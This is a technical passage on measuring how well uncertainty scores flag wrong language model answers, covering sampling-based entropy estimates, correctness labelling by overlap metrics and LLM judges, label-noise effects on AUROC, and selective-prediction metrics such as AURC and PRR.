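With ten samples, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so the model's true share for Canberra could easily be 0.4 or 0.8.

Unanimous samples are also weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, five samples will all give that answer about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and ten samples will do so about 11% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten identical answers rule out only the possibility that the model gives that answer less than 74% of the time.

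Entropy estimates based on counts are also too low on average. A single sample always gives zero. If two answers are equally likely, the true entropy is 0.69, but two samples match half the time, giving 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.69, so the estimate averages 0.35. Estimates are low because small samples often miss rare answers and because the entropy formula is concave, so random errors in the answers' estimated shares lower the result more than they raise it.

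If a model's answers have three possible meanings, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.90 nats. Estimates based on counts of sampled answers are too low on average: 0.37 nats with two samples, 0.67 with five and 0.78 with ten. For larger samples, the shortfall is roughly (M − 1)/(2K) nats, where M is the number of possible meanings and K is the number of samples.

The shortfall is therefore greatest for questions with many possible answers, which pushes the scores of the most uncertain questions closer together. The estimate also cannot exceed ln K for K samples, which is 1.61 nats for five samples and 2.30 for ten, so a cutoff chosen with ten samples will not suit a system that draws five.

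Comparing each sample only with the others, and not with itself, exactly corrects the estimated chance that two samples differ. The ten Australian answers form 45 pairs, of which 27 disagree, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 instead of 0.54. This estimate is right on average for any K of two or more.

Ranking many questions by how doubtful their answers are takes fewer samples per question than measuring the doubt about one answer precisely, because the errors on individual questions partly cancel out. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples per question and found no significant gain beyond 10.

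### A Bayesian estimate of the entropy

Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify used Bayesian statistics to deal with having few samples. Their method starts with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Here, the shares are the proportions of answers with each possible meaning. The method updates the distribution with each sampled answer, and the score is the average entropy under the updated distribution.

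Suppose the answers to a question can have three possible meanings, and the initial belief treats every division of probability among them as equally likely. The expected entropy is 0.83 nats after one answer, 0.63 after five identical answers and 0.47 after ten. The entropy estimated from counts alone is zero in all three cases.

In practice nobody knows how many meanings are possible, so the researchers estimated a distribution for that number from 200 training questions. They also used the model's probability for each sampled text as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If one text has a probability of 0.95, a single sample of it is enough to show that the entropy is low. They describe this step as key to their results.

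They tested the method on three models with 3 to 24 billion weights and four question sets. They generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions per set, drew smaller samples from these and measured AUROC on the 800 questions not used for training. The averages over the twelve pairings of model and question set are:

| Samples per question | AUROC, entropy from counts | AUROC, Bayesian estimate |
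|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Most of the benefit comes at very small sample sizes. A single sample contains no disagreement to measure, so the top row also shows how much the method depends on token probabilities. Someone with access only to the text could still use the Dirichlet part, but the gains would probably be smaller.

The belief has a variance as well as a mean, so the system can stop sampling once the variance is small enough and take more samples for harder questions. With this rule, the method needed on average 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to match its AUROC. The stopping inequality in the paper is reversed. Sampling should continue while the variance is above the threshold.

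### Beam search in place of random sampling

Random sampling often repeats the same text. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples per question from Gemma 3 4B and found that 30% to 50% of the outputs were repeats when the answer was two to four tokens long. When only the text is available, repeats are useful because the frequency of a text is an estimate of the probability the model assigns to it. If each text's probability is also available, repeats add no information.

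Beam search avoids repeats by extending several partial answers at once and keeping the most probable ones at each step, so it ends with K different texts. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each text by its share of the K texts' total probability. Suppose a search with three candidates returns Canberra with a probability of 0.54, Sydney with 0.27 and Melbourne with 0.09. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the dissimilarity for Canberra is 0.4, the combined weight of the other two answers. Without the weights, the dissimilarity would be 0.67, because two of the three texts disagree with Canberra.

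Beam search gives the same result every time, so the score has no random error, but it does have a fixed error because the search ignores the texts it did not keep. In the example, those texts have a total probability of 0.10, so the true dissimilarity could be anything from 0.36 to 0.46.

The paper presents a theorem that beam search with ten candidates estimates disagreement more accurately than ten random samples whenever the candidates cover more than 84% of the probability. This guarantee does not hold, because the proof uses the largest possible sampling error instead of the actual one. Suppose ten wordings of "Canberra" cover 85% of the probability and other cities share the rest. The true disagreement is 0.15 and the beam search estimate is zero, so its error is 0.15. The typical error of ten random samples is smaller, at 0.11.

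The experimental results do not depend on the theorem. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models with 4 or 8 billion weights on six sets of short-answer and multiple-choice questions. They evaluated each uncertainty score by its prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the answers rated most doubtful helps no more than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the worst answers are discarded first. Beam search raised the ratio for the dissimilarity score on all six models. It rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base Qwen 3 8B. The advantage was negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more.

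Kuhn and colleagues had earlier found that beam search lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.758 to 0.735. However, they used a randomised form of beam search, which produced much less varied answers than ordinary sampling.

Park and Cho reduce repetition in meaning as well as in wording. As the model writes a new answer, their method lowers the probability of tokens that would bring it closer in meaning to an earlier answer. It then reweights the finished answers to correct for this steering, so an answer that steering made twice as likely counts half as much. The method requires an entailment check for every candidate token at every step.

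### Choosing the temperature

The sampling temperature must be high enough for alternative answers to appear but low enough for the answers to make sense. In tests by Kuhn and colleagues, AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5 on both question sets. At 1.5, many answers were meaningless strings of words, and the grouping step was right only 61% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but excluded unlikely tokens, and they did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew nine samples at 0.8 in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*.

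*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) reports greater sensitivity to temperature. For Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on trivia questions and 0.3 on arithmetic problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on trivia questions was 1.0. Finding the best value for each model and task requires labelled data, so the paper proposes using several temperatures for each question. The method draws five samples, one each at 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, and calculates the score as usual.

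They tested this with four models, four question sets and several uncertainty scores. On average, AUROC was 3.77% below what the best temperature for each case gave. The shortfall was 5.34% for a fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and question sets, and 5.85% for a randomly chosen temperature.

Discrete semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.738 with mixed temperatures and 0.722 with the fixed temperature. Nearly all of this difference comes from Falcon-40B. The averages over the other three models are 0.734 and 0.732, so a sensible fixed temperature did almost as well.

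Mixing temperatures also makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. The five answers come from five different distributions, so the share that give a particular answer does not estimate the model's probability of giving it at any single temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement matched accuracy at a fixed temperature of 1, but this may not hold when temperatures are mixed.

### The cost in model calls

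Scoring K samples requires K generations besides the answer the user sees. Grouping adds two entailment checks for each pair of answers compared. Ten answers require 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, so between 18 and 90 checks. The Australian answers need 12 comparisons if a Canberra answer comes first and Melbourne comes last. That makes 11 calls to the main model, including the one for the displayed answer, and 24 to the entailment model.

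A small model can do the entailment checks quickly. Kuhn and colleagues note that comparing a pair of answers with DeBERTa took much less time than generating a single token with their main model. If a large model such as GPT-3.5 does the checks, each one is another paid call. Numbers and multiple-choice letters don't need an entailment model, because a program can compare them directly.

Generating the samples usually takes more computation than comparing them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, timed 16 methods of detecting false answers, using five samples per question for those that needed them. The methods that generated repeated answers consistently took longer than those that reused the probabilities or internal values from a single run.

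Long texts require more computation because two biographies of the same person can agree on some facts and differ on others, so each claim has to be checked separately. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the entropy over these answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. At two questions per claim, a biography with seven claims would need 42 new answers, plus any entailment checks.

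## Deciding which answers count as correct

Testing an uncertainty score requires a correctness label (right or wrong) for every answer. Question sets usually include reference answers, but models rarely repeat them word for word, so a program or a person has to decide whether each answer matches its reference. Labeling mistakes change the measured quality of the score and can change which of several scores looks best.

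*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 39% used a language model as a judge, 28% measured word overlap with the reference, 21% looked for an exact or near-exact match, and 9% used human graders. Some papers used more than one method. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automated labels compared those labels with human verdicts.

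### Matching the text of a reference answer

Exact match accepts an answer only if it has the same text as the reference. It therefore rejects "It's Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference, including the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra".

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the answer gives precision. The usual score, F1, combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Answers that score above a chosen threshold count as correct.

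| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1.00 | right |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | wrong |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.83 | right |

If the reference is one word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts correct answers of up to three words, a threshold of 0.3 up to five, and a threshold of 0.1 up to nineteen. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list published tests with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

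ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words that an answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard software returns a ROUGE-2 score of zero if either text has fewer than two words, and a BLEU score of zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the common question sets have one or two words, so an exact copy of the reference can get a BLEU score of zero.

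Other measures, such as BERTScore, use a small language model to turn both texts into lists of numbers, then compare the lists. These measures handle synonyms better but still need a threshold, and Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold varied between question sets.

Sometimes the reference answer itself is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 questions from TriviaQA, a popular trivia dataset, on which their language model judges disagreed most. Most had obvious faults. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

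### Language models and people as judges

A language model judge receives the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer, and replies yes or no. It can accept a paraphrase without a threshold. The judge in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) only compares the proposed answer with the reference and does not assess the facts itself. This restriction is sensible because a judge with the same factual error as the tested model would otherwise approve the wrong answer.

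*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels from ROUGE-L and from a judge model, GPT-4o mini, with the verdicts of three human annotators on 200 answers from a Mistral model. The annotators agreed that an answer was wrong in only 40% of the cases where ROUGE-L marked it wrong, and in 74% of the cases where the judge did. Each method caught about 96% of the answers the annotators considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these are not error rates for ordinary answers.

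Judge models have their own biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to texts and measured how much this changed the judges' decisions. The bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a stronger model.

Human graders are the usual standard, but they are expensive and do not always agree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ilia and Aziz's two annotators reached 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to ignore their own knowledge and check only whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer. This makes grading more consistent, but any error in the reference carries over into the labels.

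### Random label errors

Suppose a grader flips each label with probability p, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a more doubtful score than a right one, becomes

measured AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

At p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. To see why, take one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. There are three possibilities:

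- Both labels are true, with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The score ranks the pair as labelled 80% of the time.
- Both labels are false, with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The true order is the reverse of the labelled one, so the score matches the labels 20% of the time.
- One label is false, with probability 0.18. Both answers are really right or both are really wrong, so the score matches the labels half the time.

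The total is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.74.

This calculation assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Santilli and colleagues derive an expression without that assumption, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the grader again flips 10% of the labels. The answers labelled wrong consist of 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so b is 0.5, while a is 0.99. The measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

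The same grader therefore distorts the evaluation more when the model is more accurate. Someone comparing two models could conclude that uncertainty scores work worse on the more accurate one, when the only difference is that a larger share of its apparent errors are right answers marked wrong.

Random errors in the correctness labels do not favour any method. With balanced classes and a 10% chance of each label being flipped, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.74 and 0.70. The gap shrinks, so detecting it takes more questions, but on average the methods stay in the same order.

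### Label errors that depend on the answer

Labels can also be wrong more often for some kinds of answer than for others. If an uncertainty score is sensitive to the features that distinguish those answers, the labeling errors can change its measured AUROC more or less than they change that of other scores, which can alter how the scores rank.

Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty scores using human labels, then using automated ones. On 100 TriviaQA questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, the best score by human labels was a form of agreement, the rate at which sampled answers do not contradict the main answer. The worst was the entropy of the sampled texts without grouping by meaning. Under the least accurate automated labels, the agreement score had an average rank of 6.3 out of seven and the entropy score 1.3. With the more accurate judges, their average ranks were 1.5 and 6.0.

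Labeling errors usually lower the AUROC of the best scores most. This is partly because, by the formula above, even random errors lower a score's AUROC more the further it is from 0.5. But random errors alone would not reverse the ranking of the scores.

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much someone could improve a method's ranking by choosing the labels. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three across several models and question sets, first averaging over language model judges and then using whichever labels favoured that method most.

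| Method | In top three, average of judges | In top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

When labels were chosen to favor it, counting the tokens in an answer ranked in the top three more than half the time. This is a worst case because it assumes a deliberate search, but a researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the one that "works" could get some of the same advantage by accident.

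### How answer length distorts the comparison

Answer length is the best-documented feature that affects both uncertainty scores and correctness labels. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so scores based on text probability rate long answers as less reliable. ROUGE-L F1 also falls as an answer gets longer. A long correct answer can therefore be scored as unreliable and labeled wrong, and the test counts this as a success for the uncertainty score.

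Suppose there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group is long and half short. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. But suppose the grader marks every long answer wrong, as ROUGE-L does with one-word references and a strict threshold. Then only the 50 short right answers are labeled right, and the 150 labeled wrong include all 100 long answers. If longer answers are predicted to be wrong, those 100 are ranked correctly against the 50 labeled right, and the 50 short wrong answers tie with them. The measured AUROC is therefore (100 + 25)/150 = 0.83.

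A perfect detector, which rates every wrong answer as more doubtful than every right one, also has a measured AUROC of 0.83 on these labels. It ranks the 100 truly wrong answers correctly, but it separates the 50 long right answers from the 50 short ones no better than chance.

Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that the measured AUROC is biased if label errors are more common among answers that a score rates as doubtful, or among those it rates as confident. The direction of the bias depends on which group has more errors. The formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues give for answer-dependent errors does not fully capture this, because it assumes that a score ranks two answers with the same true label at random, even if the grader mislabelled one of them. In the example, length separates the mislabelled answers from correctly labelled ones with the same true label.

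Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four question sets and four models with about 7 billion weights, changing only which of seven methods they used to label answers as correct. Answer length alone competed well with the uncertainty scores under the word-overlap and BERT-style labels, but came last under the two language model judges. Four people also graded each of 450 answers from one of the models, and the language model judges agreed with them more than the other labels did.

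In a similar comparison, *The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with a language model judge, for a Mistral model on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, so the two methods switched order. ROUGE-L can also lower scores. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 with ROUGE-L and 0.832 with the judge. In another experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers raised an AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

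In the same paper, wrong answers tended to be longer even with labels from the judge, and the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 on Llama, against 0.773 for semantic entropy. This conflicts with Santilli and colleagues' test, where length came last. One possible reason is that they asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for length to vary. A judge biased about length could also produce some of the effect.

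Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, agree that some of the link between answer length and quality is real. Longer answers to GSM8K arithmetic problems were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps. Translation quality had almost no relation to length. They also found that dividing uncertainty scores by length reverses the bias instead of removing it, since perplexity and average token entropy fell as answers got longer.

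To correct this, they fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Where length does affect quality, they fit a second line to quality labels and restore that part of the trend. This second step works only if the quality labels are free of length bias, since otherwise it reintroduces the distortion that the first step removed.

### Averaging several judges

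Even good judges disagree with one another, and the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the AUROC of a method varied between single judge runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that. They recommend computing the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten added little benefit. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

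Statistics predicts this halving for the average of any four independent draws, and Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated it by drawing at random from a pool of 14 judge runs. It shows that the average over that pool becomes stable, but not that it is correct. If every judge flips 10% of the labels at random, each one measures 0.74 instead of 0.80, and their average is also 0.74.

A majority vote on each label can remove independent errors. With five such judges, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the measured AUROC returns to 0.795. Unfortunately, judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

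k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Neither study asked judges to compare an answer with a reference, so the correlation may be lower for that task. Even so, a panel of judges can be unanimous and wrong, just as repeated samples from one model can.

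### Choosing labels in practice

The safest evaluations use tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as arithmetic, multiple choice or code that must pass a set of tests. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. Language model judges did poorly on COLLIE because a valid text may look nothing like the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the uncertainty methods in roughly the right order.

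Exact checking still requires the program to find the answer in the model's output, and it may have failed to do so for DeepSeek-R1-8B in the dropout test on arithmetic. Results from tasks with exact checking also may not carry over to other tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the best uncertainty method differed between code, constrained writing and ordinary questions, so someone building a score for medical questions can't choose it by testing on programming problems alone.

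For free-text answers, it is better to use several language model judges together with a set of human labels. The judges should come from different model families and should not include any model used to compute the score, such as one that groups the samples for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues warn that errors in the labels could otherwise correlate with the score.

The human labels are for testing the judges on the task at hand. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 outputs from three models, which found that the judge had made one error, on a long paraphrase. Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. But they also found that judges that agreed about equally well with people could rank the uncertainty scores differently, so they advise calculating the AUROCs twice on the same answers, once with human labels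 and once with automated labels, and comparing the rankings.

A subset of 100 labeled answers is too small to separate two scores whose AUROCs differ by 0.02. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. The subset can still expose a judge that reverses the ranking.

Human labels can also help correct the automated ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of doing this for judges' verdicts in general. For AUROC, the human-checked answers give estimates of a and b, and the earlier formula can then be solved for the true AUROC. For example, a measured value of 0.74 with a + b − 1 = 0.8 implies a true value of 0.80. This works only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the score. The human-checked answers can help test this by showing whether the errors cluster among the most doubtful or the longest answers.

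The subset used for these estimates has to be a random sample. Answers on which the judges disagree are worth checking separately, because they often reveal faulty reference answers, but adding extra ones to the sample would make the judges seem less accurate than they are.

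## Measuring whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is the tendency of wrong answers to get more doubtful scores than right ones. Checking it requires a correctness label for every answer. It depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so squaring every confidence between 0 and 1 doesn't change it. It doesn't measure whether answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time.

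### AUROC on eight answers

AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(right > wrong) + ½ P(right = wrong)

Suppose a model has answered eight questions, and the score is the agreement rate, the share of samples that match the most common answer.

| Agreement rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
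|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Five right answers and three wrong ones make 15 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.3 ranks below all five right ones, which gives 5 points. The one at 0.6 ranks below four of them, which gives 4. The one at 1.0 ranks below none and ties with one, which gives 0.5. The AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs, 9.5/15, or 0.63.

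Without the wrong answer at 1.0, the score would rank 9 of 10 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.90. That answer accounts for most of the shortfall in AUROC, and no score based on these samples could have detected the error, because every sample gave the same wrong answer.

### Selective prediction

A system that uses selective prediction shows an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

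coverage = answers shown / all answers

selective risk = wrong answers shown / answers shown

| Lowest agreement rate shown | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |

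The error rate is 3 in 8 if the system answers everything and 1 in 4 if it keeps the top four answers. If it keeps only the two answers that scored 1.0, the rate rises to 1 in 2, because the stricter threshold removes two right answers and keeps the confident error.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains:

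AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident answers, and a lower AURC is better. The eight answers have an AURC of 0.35, taking r₁ as 0.5 because of the tie at the top. A score that gave every answer the same value would get 0.375, the overall error rate. A perfect ranking would still get 0.10, because rₖ includes wrong answers once k exceeds five. AURC therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking.

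AURC also gives confident errors a very large weight. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites AURC as an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case in which this weighting reversed a comparison. On a set of small photographs, AURC favoured Monte Carlo dropout over a rival method that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few of the rival's 446 errors decided the result, and the photographs behind them were ambiguous or had wrong labels. They propose counting the wrong answers shown as a share of all questions, not just of those answered. The area under that curve,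 AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In this measure, an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. But AURC's heavier weighting is reasonable for a system that will answer only the few cases it is most confident about, because those are the errors its users will see.

### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rescales the area so that 0 means random rejection and 1 means the best possible order:

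PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that shows the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, A equals 1 − AURC. The eight answers then have a PRR of (0.653 − 0.625) / (0.897 − 0.625), or about 0.10. A negative PRR means the estimated uncertainty is higher for good answers than for bad ones, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse".

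PRR also works with graded quality, such as a mark from 0 to 1 for a translation or summary. AUROC needs a cut-off to turn those marks into right and wrong. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that researchers have chosen such cut-offs arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare.

PRR values are also hard to compare when they cover different portions of the rejection curve, so a PRR means little unless the paper states which portion it covers. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes it over only the first half of the rejections, because rejecting more than half the answers is rarely practical. Doing the same with the eight answers raises their PRR from 0.10 to 0.41, because it leaves out the part of the curve where few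 answers remain and the confident error weighs most.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a reviewer checks every answer with an agreement rate of 0.6 or less. That flags three answers, two of them wrong. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 2/3. Recall, the share of wrong answers flagged, is also 2/3. To avoid choosing one threshold, average precision takes the precision at the point where each wrong answer is caught:

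average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/8) / 3 = 0.68

The result with wrong answers as the target is far above the 0.375 that a constant score would get. Treating right answers as the target gives a similar result, 0.69, but this is barely above the 0.625 that a constant score would then get.

A metric computed at a single threshold, such as F1, can be higher for accepting every answer than for using a score that separates right answers from wrong ones well. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence score had an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers it accepted were right (precision), and it accepted 76% of the right answers (recall). Accepting every answer gave a precision of 81% and a recall of 100%. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 for the trained score and 0.89 for accepting everything.

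McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better than AUROC when errors are rare, although researchers often recommend precision-recall measures in such cases. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that when the two disagree, the precision-recall area favours scores that do better among the highest-ranked answers, but is imprecise in small samples with few positives.

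| Measure | Eight answers | Constant score | Perfect ranking | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1 | comparing rankings of right and wrong answers before anyone has set a threshold |
| AURC | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.10 | comparing whole systems, including their accuracy, when confident errors matter most |
| PRR | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | tasks with graded quality |
| Average precision, wrong answers | 0.68 | 0.375 | 1 | finding a short list of answers for people to check |

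### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should reflect what each kind of mistake costs:

cost = C₁ × wrong answers shown + C₂ × right answers withheld

If showing a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 and withholding a right one carries a penalty of 1, showing all eight answers gives a total penalty of 9 and showing none gives 5. The best threshold is 0.7, which shows one wrong answer and withholds one right one, for a total of 4. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 4, showing nothing gives the lowest total, because the confident error passes every threshold. If people have to check the withheld answers, the total should also include a penalty for each of them.

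If the confidence can be read as a probability, we can skip adding up penalties on labelled answers and show an answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds C₁/(C₁ + C₂). With C₁ = 3 and C₂ = 1, that threshold is 75%. Adding up the penalties works for any score, calibrated or not.

Other designers start from a target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) fixes an acceptable error rate and compares scores by the coverage they achieve at that rate. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) studies a small model that marks students' work and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. The paper picks the cheapest threshold that keeps agreement with human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, within 0.02 of the larger model's. Whatever the rule, the labelled answers used to choose a threshold should not be used to report its performance, because the choice partly fits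 chance patterns in those answers.

Small sample counts leave few thresholds to choose from. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) put 130 prompts to four models, drew five samples each time and scored the entropy of the answers. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 gave 81.0% coverage and 90.5% accuracy. The results were identical because the smallest possible disagreement among five samples, a 4–1 split, has an entropy of just over 0.50 nats, so every threshold in that range accepts an answer only when all five samples agree. Arana and colleagues instead take the identical results as a sign that the method does not need careful tuning. No stricter threshold exists, so a designer who needed 95% accuracy over these prompts could not get it from this score.

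### The same AUROC at different error rates

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose a score has two levels, and 80% of right answers but 40% of wrong ones get the high level. Its AUROC is 0.70 whatever the model's accuracy, but the share of high-scoring answers that are right depends on that accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | AUROC | Error rate at the high level | Error rate at the low level |
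|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 33% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 5% | 25% |

With the more accurate model, three out of four answers that the score flags as doubtful are right. PRR's normalisation makes it mostly resilient to such differences in accuracy between models, which is why *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers it. In this example, PRR still rises from 0.37 to 0.43 as accuracy rises, although the score separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

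Using a score with a high AUROC can still mean withholding many right answers. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) scored a Llama 2 chat model's answers to trivia questions by semantic entropy. Rejecting the most uncertain 25% raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%, which implies that about 15 of every 25 rejected answers were right.

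### Too few errors, or too few right answers

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the right answers or the wrong ones. For an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.04 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. With 990 right and 10 wrong, it rises to between about 0.05 and 0.08, depending on how the scores are distributed, even though the test has ten times as many questions.

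Accurate models are hard to evaluate because they make few errors. Arana and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 130 prompts, and its accuracy figures imply only 14 errors. They measured an AUROC of 0.643, with a 95% interval from 0.514 to 0.768, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good.

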